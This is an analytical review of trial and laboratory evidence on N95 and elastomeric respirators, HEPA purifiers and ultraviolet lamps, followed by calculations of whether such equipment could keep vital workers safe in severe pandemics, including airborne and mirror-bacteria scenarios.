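In the largest American trial, *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel*, staff who wore N95s did not catch fewer influenza infections than staff who wore surgical masks, even though N95s fit more tightly. Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues (2019) followed 2,371 outpatient staff over four winters. Laboratory-confirmed influenza occurred in 8.2 percent of the N95 group per season and 7.2 percent of the surgical mask group (odds ratio 1.18, 0.95–1.45). The lower end of that range represents a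 reduction of only about 5 percent in the odds of infection with N95s.

Staff in that trial were told to wear their assigned mask when close to patients with respiratory illness. They did not wear it in the break room or at home, and only about 65 percent said they always wore it when they were supposed to. The trial is therefore good evidence that N95s worn in this way add little protection against seasonal influenza, but much weaker evidence about the effect of wearing an N95 all day.

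*A Randomized Clinical Trial of Three Options for N95 Respirators and Medical Masks in Health Workers* (MacIntyre, Wang and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to that question. It assigned 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing to wear surgical masks throughout the shift, N95s throughout the shift, or N95s only during risky tasks. Over about a month, 17 percent of the surgical mask group developed a respiratory illness, compared with 11.8 percent of those who wore N95s for risky tasks and 7.2 percent of those who wore them throughout the shift. One would expect this order if time in the respirator matters. But the outcome was based mostly on symptoms, and the trial had too few confirmed influenza cases to compare influenza rates between the groups.

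In *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers*, Loeb, Bartholomew and colleagues (2022) compared surgical masks with N95s among 1,009 health workers in Canada, Israel, Pakistan and Egypt. In the N95 group, 9.3 percent were infected, compared with 10.5 percent in the surgical mask group. Their estimate is consistent with anything from a 41 percent lower rate with N95s to a 30 percent higher one. They designed the trial only to check that surgical masks did not double the risk, so it could not detect a smaller advantage for N95s. Many participants probably caught the virus outside work, where neither group was wearing the assigned mask.

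None of these trials tested elastomeric respirators, the type that most stockpile plans favor.

### The Cochrane review and the argument over it

In January 2023, Cochrane, an international organization known for careful reviews of medical trials, updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, in which Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues pooled the randomized trials of masks. Compared with no masks, surgical masks made little or no difference to influenza-like or COVID-like illness (ratio 0.95, 0.84–1.09) or to laboratory-confirmed infection (1.01, 0.72–1.42). The ratios for N95s compared with surgical masks were 1.10 (0.90–1.34) for confirmed influenza and 0.82 (0.66–1.03) for influenza-like illness.

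Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks made any difference, and a *New York Times* columnist cited the review as proof that mask mandates had failed. In March 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that the review showed masks don't work "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She explained that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive.

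The two sides were partly answering different questions. The trials in the review mostly measured the effect of handing out masks, including to people who then didn't wear them. A health minister deciding whether to distribute masks needs that result, but someone about to enter a room with an infected person needs to know the effect of wearing one. Even for handing out masks, a range of 0.72 to 1.42 is compatible with a useful benefit, so Jefferson's summary was too strong.

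Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues (2024) went further in *Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections*, which draws on laboratory and observational research as well as trials. They argue that earlier reviews diluted the effect by pooling trials of continuous respirator use with trials of occasional use. They conclude that masks work if people wear them correctly and consistently, and that respirators work better. The physical reasoning is sound, and the Beijing trial supports it. But several of these researchers had publicly advocated masks, MacIntyre had led the Beijing trial, and the conclusion depends heavily on a few trials that used symptoms as the outcome.

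### Ultraviolet light from 1937 to the guinea pigs

Trials of air disinfection are much older. In 1937, William Wells and his colleagues began installing ultraviolet lamps in the upper part of classrooms at a school in Germantown, Philadelphia, and later in nearby Swarthmore. When measles broke out in 1941, it infected about 13 percent of susceptible pupils in classrooms with lamps and 54 percent in those without, as Wells, Wells and Wilder reported in *The Environmental Control of Epidemic Contagion* (1942).

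Other researchers tried to repeat the Germantown success but could not. Perkins, Bahlke and Silverman (1947) put lamps in large rural schools in New York State and saw no overall reduction in measles. The pupils rode to school together in crowded buses without lamps. In a trial in Southall, west of London, reported in 1954, lamps had little effect on children's illness overall. These children also mixed outside school. The most likely explanation is that the Germantown pupils met infected children mainly in class, while pupils in the later trials also met them elsewhere, although nobody measured this at the time.

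When the 1957 influenza pandemic began, the veterans' hospital in Livermore, California, already had upper-room lamps in one building. According to McLean (1961), influenza infected 4 of 209 patients in that building (2 percent) and 75 of 396 patients in buildings without lamps (19 percent). Patients were not assigned to the buildings at random, and an outbreak can miss one building by chance, which would make the lamps look effective even if they weren't. Still, the difference is large, and these patients rarely went anywhere else.

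Experiments with guinea pigs avoided the problem of exposure elsewhere. In the late 1950s, Richard Riley, Wells and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Baltimore to animals living above it. The animals breathing untreated air kept catching tuberculosis, but none caught it if their air had first passed ultraviolet lamps. *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* (Escombe, Moore and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of upper-room lamps on a ward in Lima, Peru. Tuberculosis infected 35 percent of the guinea pigs that breathed the ward's air on days when the lamps were off, and 9.5 percent of those that breathed it on days when the lamps were on. In a South African hospital, Mphaphlele and colleagues (2015) estimated that similar lamps prevented about 80 percent of infections.

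These experiments are the clearest demonstrations that cleaning the air of an occupied building can prevent infection. The result should carry over to filters that remove pathogens at the same rate, because an animal's risk depends on how many infectious bacteria remain in the air, regardless of how the rest were removed. But the guinea pigs breathed only air that had already left the room, so the experiments didn't test whether cleaning the air protects someone sitting close to a coughing patient.

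### Nursing homes since 2021

Nursing homes seem like a good place to test air cleaning because residents spend most of their time in one building and respiratory infections often put them in the hospital. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, July 2026), the largest trial so far, compared English homes that received HEPA purifiers with homes that carried on as usual. Each equipped home received up to five purifiers for communal rooms and one each for the bedrooms of up to 16 residents. Staff recorded symptoms every day for one winter.

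A smaller Australian trial had better blinding. In *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, Thottiyil Sultanmuhammed Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues (2024) put purifiers in residents' bedrooms and swapped them halfway through. Residents had a machine with a HEPA filter for one period and an identical machine without the filter for the other. Neither they nor the researcher who recorded infections knew which machine had the filter.

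Two research teams tested ultraviolet light instead. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted conventional germicidal units in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms in Australia, then switched them on and off in six-week periods over more than two years. In Denmark, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, installed far-UVC lamps in the common rooms of one home and in the common rooms and bedrooms of another, then compared both with ten homes that had no lamps. The Danish team did not assign homes at random.

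| Trial | Equipment | Sample | Infections relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | HEPA, bedrooms and communal rooms | 91 homes, 1,158 residents | 0.92 (0.64–1.33) |
| Thottiyil Sultanmuhammed Abdul Khadar and colleagues | HEPA, bedrooms only | 3 homes, 135 residents | 0.57 (0.32–1.04), odds ratio |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Ultraviolet, communal areas only | 4 homes, 380 beds | 0.91 (0.77–1.09) |
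| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC, common rooms | 1 equipped home, 76 residents | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC, common rooms and bedrooms | 1 equipped home, 89 residents | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

Every estimate is below 1, but only one range excludes 1, and it comes from the weakest design. The 88 percent reduction in the first Danish home is hard to believe. The home with more lamps did worse, and the outcome included urinary tract infections, which seldom spread through the air. The first home also had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily. With one home in each group, nobody can separate the effect of the lamps from the effects of other differences between the homes. The paper lists UV Medico, the lamps' manufacturer, among its affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

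The English trial is much stronger, but its purifiers supplied little clean air. Bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and delivered 60 cubic meters per hour. In a bedroom of 50 cubic meters, the average size in the Australian trial, that would be only 1.2 equivalent air changes per hour. The Australian purifiers provided at least 8 air changes per hour by day and 3 on the night setting. In that trial, 25 percent of residents caught an infection with the filter, compared with 34 percent without it. More clean air may explain the better result, or it may be luck, since the trial was small and most of the difference arose in its first half.

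In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen, an exposure scientist at Harvard, raised another problem with the English trial, which was that it was unclear how often the purifiers had been on. According to staff records, the typical unit was in use on 97 percent of days, but no researcher visited to check, and a unit that ran for only part of a day could count as in use. Hay replied that the trial was meant to show what filters achieve in ordinary homes, with all their difficulties. That is a fair defense of the trial as a guide for care home managers, but it does not make the trial a good test of what clean air can do.

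Hay and colleagues had enough participants to detect a halving of infections, but they acknowledge that a 25 percent reduction remains possible. They also found 43 percent fewer days on antibiotics and about half as many days of fever, delirium or physical decline among residents who had filters only in communal rooms. They treat both findings as probable false positives because they tested so many outcomes. This seems right, particularly because residents who also had filters in their bedrooms showed no such clear gains.

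The Australian ultraviolet trial also produced a more favorable result than the one in the table. When Shoubridge and colleagues modeled the running total of infections over the whole study, they found 12.2 percent fewer with the lamps on, a statistically significant difference. They chose this analysis after the trial had run much longer than planned. Chance differences in the early weeks also carry forward in a running total, and a model can only partly correct for them. The planned comparison, with 227 infections against 248, deserves more weight.

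### Schools and day care

Trials in schools usually count absences, because testing every child for viruses is expensive. The most ambitious recent trial, *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026), randomized 317 classrooms in 51 Nebraska elementary schools to one of three kinds of HEPA purifier or to a purifier without a filter. The filtered machines delivered about 520 to 590 cubic meters of clean air per hour, or nearly 3 eACH in a classroom of 200 cubic meters. That is slightly more than the increase Patel and colleagues recommend for vital workplaces.

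Particle levels fell, but the filters had no detectable effect on absence due to illness over the whole year. The abstract does report decreases in fall and spring. In the one fall model that the researchers reported in full, classrooms with plain HEPA filters had about 7 percent less absence, with a range from 29 percent less to 22 percent more. The researchers fitted 24 seasonal models, so some favorable results are likely by chance. They also had to exclude about 40 percent of students because their records linked them to more than one classroom. A separate analysis of the same project found no gain in overall attendance.

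*Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, 2025) measured viruses in the air, a step before infection. It used samples from 200 American classrooms that had received either four HEPA purifiers or four sham purifiers for an asthma trial. Nearly every sample contained genetic material from at least one respiratory virus. Real purifiers cut the number of different viruses by about one per classroom, but the odds ratio for a high overall level of virus was 0.50 with a range from 0.08 to 3.25, which is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase.

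*Technical performance and perceived feasibility of mobile air cleaning devices in classrooms* (de Korne, Romijnders and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in five Dutch schools. The purifiers halved particle levels but did not measurably reduce microbes in the air. The study sampled those microbes from dust that settled over three weeks, which is a crude measure of what children inhale. Many teachers disliked the machines because they made the rooms less comfortable. The pilot's most useful result is its calculation that a proper trial would need 40 to 70 schools to detect a 20 to 25 percent reduction in absence.

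Most trials with encouraging results have been far smaller than that. In a Swiss school, *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reports 13 absences for respiratory infection with air cleaners and 22 without, among 38 students, for an adjusted ratio of 0.73 (0.44–1.18). In Helsinki, parents of children at two day-care centers with air cleaners missed an average of 3.77 days of work because of a sick child, against 5.53 days for parents at other centers, according to *The effect of room air cleaners on infection control in day care* (2024). Only 43 children in the study attended the two centers, and centers differ in many ways besides their air. In a later crossover study at four Helsinki centers, infections fell from 0.95 to 0.78 per child per month, but only 51 children remained in the final analysis. The Finnish city of Vaasa tried purifiers in one center for five months, and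 its *Additional air purifiers were tested in daycare* (2025) reports no significant change in sick leave among children or staff.

A trial in Bradford, in northern England, was supposed to provide firmer evidence. *Class-ACT* (Noakes, Burridge and colleagues, 2023) divided 30 primary schools among HEPA purifiers, ultraviolet units and neither, but the ultraviolet group was dropped because schools lacked guidance on using the lamps. The filters cut particles by 48 percent. *Air Filtration*, a leaflet from the teachers' union NASUWT, relays a claim made to a parliamentary group that schools with air cleaners had significantly lower absence, and suggests that purifiers could be the most cost-effective way to raise educational standards. The trial is too small to support these conclusions, because with roughly ten schools in each group, one bad outbreak could shift the comparison.

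Reviews can make the school evidence look stronger than it is. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 publications and concluded that ventilation and filtration reduce the risk of infection, but only five of them were intervention studies. Most of the others observed schools as they were or modeled them, and many measured carbon dioxide or a calculated risk rather than illness. A model that assumes infection depends on the dose of shared air will always predict that cleaner air reduces infection.

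### Why cleaner air may not mean fewer infections

The gap between laboratory and trial results is probably due mainly to exposure elsewhere. Suppose a child gets 40 percent of their exposure from classroom air and the rest at home, on the bus and from friends at close range. A purifier that halves the dose from classroom air then cuts total exposure by 20 percent. A trial designed to detect a 50 percent reduction will usually miss an effect of that size, even if the purifier works as well as it did in the laboratory.

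Part-time use has the same effect on masks. In Bangladesh, observers saw 42 percent of people wearing a mask properly. If everyone wore a perfect respirator for 42 percent of their exposure, their dose would fall only 1.7-fold. Hospital staff who wear an N95 only near patients they know to be ill are still exposed through colleagues, family and patients whose infections nobody has recognized.

Repeated exposure makes the measured effect smaller still. If a virus gives each child a 10 percent chance of infection every week, 88 percent will have caught it after 20 weeks. Halving the weekly chance to 5 percent leaves 64 percent infected, so a device that halves the risk each week prevents only about a quarter of the season's infections and delays the rest. Delaying a cold has little value, but delaying infection could matter a great deal if a vaccine were on its way.

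School absences are an imprecise measure of airborne infection because they include stomach bugs, headaches and family trips recorded as illness, which air filters can't prevent. If only half of absences are due to airborne infections, a 20 percent reduction in those infections reduces absences by 10 percent. Infections also come in clusters. Twenty cases in one nursing home may be a single outbreak, so researchers learn much less from them than from twenty unrelated cases, and adding more homes to a trial helps more than adding more residents in the same homes.

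Some gaps may reflect a real weakness of the equipment. If most colds spread by touch or at conversational distance, an air purifier will prevent few of them however long it runs. Hay and colleagues give this as one possible explanation, but they did not monitor the air, so they can't tell whether the filters failed to clean it or cleaned it without preventing infections.

### What null results imply for a lethal pandemic

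If infection meant probable death, people would wear respirators for longer, put up with noisy purifiers and avoid parties and buses, where they could be infected despite being protected at work. Most people in the mask trials had little to fear, so their low rates of mask use are a poor guide to mask use in a pandemic that kills a large share of those it infects.

Some evidence comes from health workers exposed to SARS, which killed about one in ten of the people it infected in 2003. Seto, Tsang and colleagues (2003) questioned 254 exposed staff in five Hong Kong hospitals, 13 of whom had caught it. None of the 69 who reported using masks, gloves, gowns and hand washing together became infected. Staff answered after they knew who had fallen ill, which could have biased their memories, and because these 69 used all four precautions, their protection can't be attributed to masks alone. SARS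 was also less contagious than measles or the later variants of COVID-19.

A lack of fear only partly explains the disappointing trials. Fear doesn't make a respirator seal over a beard, and the hospital staff who skipped their N95s had training and sick patients in front of them. The same equipment would also have to work better against a more contagious pathogen. And a null result is not evidence of success, even if the trial was weak. The expectation that respirators would work in a catastrophe rests on laboratory measurements and an assumption about behavior that no trial has tested.

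The excuse is weaker for filters and lamps, whose main attraction is that they don't depend on behavior. Frightened managers could install more of them and turn them up, and the English trial shows how much room there is to do so. But in the silent scenario nobody would be frightened, so trials in ordinary schools and nursing homes would be the relevant evidence. So far they suggest that today's purifiers, at the settings people tolerate, prevent a small share of infections or none.

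### How strong the evidence is for each tool

There is good reason to believe that a respirator that fits protects a person who keeps it on. The evidence comes mainly from measurements of particles, with some support from the Beijing trial and from SARS. The evidence that distributing masks reduces infection in a population is moderate at best and points to a small benefit. No trial has shown that N95s protect better than surgical masks against laboratory-confirmed viral infection, and elastomeric respirators have not been tested in any infection trials.

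HEPA filters remove particles from real rooms, but the evidence that they prevent illness is weak. The results of the better trials are as consistent with a 10 or 20 percent reduction as with no reduction. A Norwegian school trial may narrow this down. *Classroom air purifiers for reducing school absence* (2025) describes a plan to compare purifiers supplying 3 air changes per hour with near-idle ones supplying 0.3, in 32 schools in the winter of 2025–26 and another 30 the following winter. The number of schools is within the range the Dutch researchers calculated, but the trial could still miss a modest effect.

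Conventional ultraviolet light has the best direct evidence of stopping airborne infection, which comes from the guinea pig experiments, and the Livermore result suggests it can work for people who stay in one building. Results since Germantown have mostly been disappointing for people who move around, and the one modern randomized trial in nursing homes found a reduction of about 9 percent that may be due to chance. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for another randomized trial, in French nursing homes.

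Far-UVC has the largest gap between laboratory and field evidence. It performs very well in test chambers, but the only field evidence on infections comes from two Danish nursing homes that were not chosen at random. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial in Canadian long-term care, which would be the first real test of whether the lamps prevent illness.

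## Could they keep a society running through the worst pandemics?

The claim that respirators and air cleaners could get a country through a pandemic that kills everyone it infects rests on calculations, because no trial can test this. The most detailed calculations come from Patel and colleagues, whose study Open Philanthropy helped fund. They ask whether a country could keep enough vital workers healthy until a vaccine arrives.

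Estimates of how many workers are vital vary widely. Patel and colleagues start from a US advisory council's 2007 figures of about 12 million people in the most critical jobs and 17 million in critical jobs overall. After adjusting for growth in the labor force, they estimate 16 million, or about 5 percent of the population. Other estimates run as high as 45 million. Patel and colleagues count the defense as successful if more than half of these workers escape infection, a threshold they call arbitrary. A power company that lost 40 percent of its operators would pass this test but might not be able to keep supplying electricity.

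### The fast pandemic

In the fast scenario, infections double every 3.43 days. Patel and colleagues take this rate from the Chinese province of Hubei after its lockdown in January 2020, so it already reflects strict stay-at-home orders. Starting from one infected vital worker, the number reaches 8 million, half the workforce, after about 23 doublings:

3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

They assume everyone can get a vaccine 130 days after the first death, which comes soon after the first case. The vaccine would therefore arrive about seven weeks too late.

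The formula ignores the slowdown as a pathogen runs out of people to infect, but a standard correction adds only about three days. The number of workers infected at the start matters more. If an attacker infected 1,000 vital workers at once, the disease would reach half the workforce by about day 45. The doubling time matters most. If it were 5.7 days instead of 3.43, the workforce would last the full 130 days, so equipment could pass this test by slowing the epidemic without stopping it.

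Patel and colleagues use the room model to work out how much equipment a country needs. They assume that each infectious person sheds 10,000 live pathogens per hour. Only about the most infectious 5 percent of measles patients come near that rate. They also assume that a single pathogen is enough to infect someone and that none die in the air. In their scenario, a hospital worker spends 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours a day for 130 days, in rooms with one infectious person per 100 cubic meters. With one air change per hour and no mask, that worker would inhale 100,000 pathogens.

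To bring this down to one, the inward protection factor, the outward protection factor and the hourly removal rate must multiply to 100,000. Elastomeric respirators with a factor of 200 in each direction give a product of 40,000, so ventilation and air cleaning must provide 2.5 air changes per hour. The whole United States would need 16 million elastomeric respirators that filter exhaled air and, if each worker has 100 square meters of floor space, about 10 million fan-and-filter units.

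The plan has no spare protection. If workers take their respirators off for 1 percent of the time, about five minutes per shift, their inward protection factor falls from 200 to 67. If infected colleagues also unmask for 1 percent of the time, at unrelated times, the room needs about 22 air changes per hour instead of 2.5.

Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone complies fully, so only vital workers meet anyone from outside their household. China, New Zealand and Singapore were nearly this strict during COVID-19, but Patel and colleagues concede that fear of infection would probably keep many vital workers at home in a real emergency.

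Other assumptions make the requirement too strict for most pathogens. If infected people shed a tenth as much and it took ten pathogens to infect someone, the required total would fall from 100,000 to 1,000, and two good respirators would far exceed it. The model also keeps the share of infectious people in the room constant, although successful protection would reduce it. Patel and colleagues expect that some factories could reduce that share to zero within days.

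A larger problem is that the room model shows how to protect one worker in one kind of room, while the 79-day figure describes an epidemic across a country. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind the two calculations may not match, and they do not show that their equipment would lengthen the doubling time from 3.43 days to 5.7. Much of the spread during a lockdown is likely to happen inside households, where a respirator worn at work prevents infection only by keeping the worker from bringing the disease home.

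They propose a partial test in isolated military barracks. Some barracks would use the full set of measures while others carried on as usual, and researchers would track common respiratory viruses in both. If ordinary viruses still spread in the protected barracks, the measures would fail against a worse pathogen. Success would be much weaker evidence that they work, because seasonal viruses are far less contagious than the one in the scenario.

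### The four-pillars plan

Snyder-Beattie's plan has the same purpose. He told 80,000 Hours that it is basically a plan to buy time until medical countermeasures can end the emergency. It sets a target for each of the other three pillars:

- **Protective equipment:** Most of the world's critical workers can get an elastomeric respirator with a fit factor above 100 within 24 hours. The goal for the United States is a stockpile of 30 million by the end of 2027.
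- **Hardened buildings:** A randomly chosen group of people can convert a building within two weeks, using materials that are already at hand or in a stockpile, so that it cuts their exposure to outdoor pathogens 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold.
- **Detection:** Authorities recognize any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they must notice it when about 0.1 percent of people have caught it.

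Snyder-Beattie thinks all three could be in place for less than $1 billion. For a disease that spreads only between people, he thinks only respirators are essential in the short run, since people who stay home can safely take them off.

Snyder-Beattie's case for respirators depends on their filtering both the air people breathe out and the air they breathe in. If an infected person and someone nearby each wear a respirator that filters out all but a hundredth of the aerosol, the dose falls 10,000-fold. He told 80,000 Hours that "basically nothing" gets through at that level, because a human body can only produce so much aerosol.

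For measles, the numbers support him. He estimates in his plan that one person with measles could infect at most about one coworker every four minutes in a typical workplace. Cutting transmission 10,000-fold would lengthen that interval to 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Someone who worked ten shifts while infectious would then infect about 0.12 coworkers on average, so the outbreak would die out at work.

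The claim that nothing gets through is too strong for the pathogen Patel and colleagues imagine. Two masks with a factor of 100 supply only a tenth of the protection they call for, and making up the rest would take ten air changes per hour. Their pathogen may be impossible, but the limit on human aerosol does not rule it out, because it caps only the volume of fluid a person breathes out. The danger also depends on how many pathogens that fluid contains and how few it takes to infect someone.

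### Getting respirators to workers and keeping them on

Snyder-Beattie says delivering respirators is not a hard technical problem, and imagines essential workers waking up to find one on the doorstep. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought this could take a few days, since most British and American homes already get daily deliveries. A commenter on the plan doubted it, because emergency agencies are used to regional disasters and this one would strike everywhere at once, including where the drivers and warehouse staff live. Another commenter replied that the US military's logistics agency could do it.

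The 24-hour target is stricter than the fast scenario requires. If one person starts the outbreak and doctors notice it quickly, it causes only about 430 infections in the first 30 days, so a two-week delivery would still arrive in time. The target matters when the outbreak is detected late or an attacker strikes many cities at once.

Deciding who gets supplies may be harder than delivering them. The federal government sends supplies from the US stockpile to states that request them, and each state chooses the recipients. Nobody has settled who counts as a vital worker. Patel and colleagues suggest a separate stockpile that the federal government could release without waiting for requests. They would first supply the people who make and deliver respirators and air cleaners, because nobody else can get equipment without those workers. Storing respirators at power stations and waterworks in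 advance would avoid much of the problem.

Poor fit is a fairly small worry. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the model he favors fits 90 percent of faces at the first attempt without training, though he warned his bearded interviewer that he would have trouble. Roughly 50 percent or less of visitors to the Minnesota State Fair got a good fit with an N95, but the two figures come from different masks and different tests. If the other 10 percent get a protection factor of only 10, the combined protection drops from 10,000 to about 2,800. A worker with measles would then infect about 0.4 coworkers over ten shifts, so the outbreak would still shrink.

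Taking masks off reduces protection far more. If everyone had a perfect fit but unmasked for 5 percent of the shift, about the length of a short lunch, combined protection would fall to about 280. A worker with measles would then infect about four others in ten shifts. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes people unmask at unrelated times, but coworkers usually eat together.

Snyder-Beattie says his team has not tested how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he had not worn one for a full work week, though his team planned to try. He expects people to tolerate the moisture and muffled speech to stay alive, and they probably would for a few weeks. But a worker who has to shout instructions across a noisy control room for four months may still lift the mask, even if frightened.

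All these problems would be harder in poorer countries. Families without savings, running water or home deliveries can't stay indoors for 130 days, so a larger share of the population would need respirators. Snyder-Beattie considers the United States a good place to begin because it produces enough food and energy for itself, but he wants to extend the plan to other countries. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to help, since a country that protected only its own workers might be unable to make a vaccine. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries.

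The plan could also fail if the pandemic coincided with another disaster. Soviet planners intended to use biological weapons after a nuclear attack, when roads and power lines would already be in ruins. Snyder-Beattie concedes that the plan is not robust to this, although respirators already in people's homes would still work and would also keep out fallout. He also assumes that somebody can stop the attacker from releasing one new pathogen after another.

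### The silent pandemic

HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it in the 1980s, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. In the silent scenario, a similar pathogen spreads through the air. Patel and colleagues assume that infections double every 1.6 days, based on China's outbreak after it dropped its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. With no one wearing respirators or taking other precautions, half of the US population is infected after 44 days.

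People would need early warning of a pandemic to know when to start wearing masks. Patel and colleagues propose looking for unfamiliar genetic sequences in 10,000 nasal swabs a day and in wastewater from aircraft at ten major airports. They want the system to detect a new disease before 1 percent of people have caught it. They calculate that this would require sequencing about 515 million fragments a day from the swabs and 90 billion from the wastewater, although their summary lists 16 million and 145 billion.

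Such a system could be built with current technology. Snyder-Beattie expected the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US monitoring project funded by his team, to detect a pathogen at about the 1 percent level by the end of 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that this was "not very good". A pathogen that doubles every 1.6 days goes from 1 percent to 50 percent in only nine days. Detecting it at 0.1 percent would give about five more days of warning but require roughly ten times as much sequencing. Wastewater monitoring also needs sewers, which much of the world lacks, although swabs and portable sequencers could fill some of the gap.

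Even a timely alarm might not persuade anyone. It would show only that an unfamiliar sequence was spreading among people who felt well, and Patel and colleagues note that it would not reveal how severe the disease was. A government would have nine days to conclude that the infection was deadly, shut down the country and hand out respirators, so delivering them within 24 hours would help a great deal. About 3.4 million Americans would already be infected, and some of them would be vital workers or live with one. The study suggests that families might have to wear respirators at home and sleep in separate rooms.

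Air cleaners and ultraviolet lamps that are already running work before anyone detects an outbreak. This is the best argument for installed defenses over stockpiles, but its strength depends on how much transmission the devices prevent.

### How much clean air could slow an epidemic

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. This average is the reproduction number, R. To stop growth, a defense must prevent at least a fraction 1 − 1/R of infections.

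In a draft they later replaced, a group of biosecurity researchers estimated that installing better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light throughout buildings would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68 percent. They acknowledged that nobody could precisely estimate the effect on a whole population. The table shows the effects of a 68 percent cut and of a cut half that size.

| R without defenses | R after a 68% cut | R after a 34% cut | Cut needed to stop growth |
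|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 80% |
| 15 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 93% |

A 68 percent cut in transmission would be just enough to stop a disease with an R of 3. If R were 15, about the level of measles, the cut would only lower it to nearly 5, and the disease would still reach almost everyone. The same researchers counted the 68 percent cut as about a third of the way to a 98 percent cut. This makes sense because the effects of defenses multiply. One 68 percent cut leaves 32 percent of transmission, and three combined leave about 3 percent.

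Clean air may well cut transmission by less than 68 percent. If 40 percent of transmission happens by touch, at close range or in homes without air cleaners, then perfect equipment everywhere else would cut it by only 60 percent, and cases of a disease with an R of 3 would keep growing. The trials in schools and nursing homes have not shown an effect as large as 68 percent, although they tested weaker equipment in only a few buildings.

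A partial cut in R could still slow the spread. If each round of infection takes the same number of days as before, lowering R from 15 to 4.8 would make the doubling time about 1.7 times as long. In the silent scenario, half of the population would be infected after about 76 days instead of 44, and the time between an alarm at 1 percent and infection of half the population would grow from 9 days to about 16. This delay is useful only if a detection system exists, because without one the disease would still reach nearly everyone before the first symptoms.

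### When the danger is outdoors

In the saturating scenario, infection does not have to come from other people. Mirror bacteria are the main example. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. The immune system recognizes molecules by their shape, so it might fail to detect these bacteria. They could meanwhile feed on the few nutrients in blood that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

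Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and most of the scientists who once hoped to make them now agree that it should not be done. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that if someone released them, the chance of a catastrophe would probably be above 10 percent but not necessarily above 80. He imagines tiny amounts of them almost everywhere, growing in infected plants and animals and blowing in through windows. He does not expect them to take over the soil, because although they would escape the viruses and predatory microbes that normally limit bacteria, they would have less to eat and would adapt more slowly.

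Source control no longer helps in such a world, because the pathogens come from trees, soil and dust rather than from infected people's breath. If two people wear masks with a protection factor of 100, each is protected by a factor of 100, not the 10,000 they would get if one were exhaling the pathogen and the other inhaling it. Staying at home is not enough either, because outdoor air leaks into ordinary buildings.

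Patel and colleagues estimate how much protection people would need if the bacteria built up over a year and averaged 10,000 per cubic meter of outdoor air. Without protection, a person who breathes 1 cubic meter per hour would inhale about 88 million of them in that year. If a single bacterium can kill, protection must reduce the number inhaled by an average factor of close to 100 million.

The design for reaching this figure works like a high-containment laboratory in reverse. Workers seal a warehouse or gymnasium and blow air into it through two HEPA filters in a row, each of which stops 99.99 percent of the bacteria. The fans keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through the cracks rather than in. This gives a protection factor of 200 million. People wear respirators while they work there, then eat and sleep in tents inside the building, each with another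 filter. An air lock and disinfectants clean anyone who comes in.

The design fails if even a little air leaks inward. By the study's formula, a leak equal to 1 percent of the filtered air supply would cut the building's protection from 200 million to about 200. Patel and colleagues do not know whether overpressure would hold in a large building when the wind blows or people use the doors. They also cite 1970s tests at Los Alamos that suggested diminishing returns from stacking filters. They therefore recommend research and prototypes, and would give the first finished shelters to national leaders and the workers who support them.

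Some people would still have to go outside to repair power lines and deliver food. For someone outdoors four hours a day, the formula requires a protection factor of about 15 million. The study prints 43.8 million, but that would be the figure for 12 hours a day. No respirator that filters outside air comes close to either number. Patel and colleagues suggest a gas-tight suit with its own closed air supply, which should in theory let nothing in, but they have no data on how well such suits perform.

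Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about simple equipment. In the 80,000 Hours interview he saw a "decent chance" that a protection factor of 100 would be enough, because there may be far fewer bacteria in the air. A worker who spends four hours a day outdoors in a mask with that protection factor would inhale fewer than one bacterium a year only if the air contained less than about 0.07 bacteria per cubic meter, roughly 150,000 times below the average in the study. If it took 1,000 bacteria to cause an infection, the limit would rise to about 70 per cubic meter. Nobody knows the concentration or the infectious dose, and the value of a respirator stockpile in this scenario depends on both.

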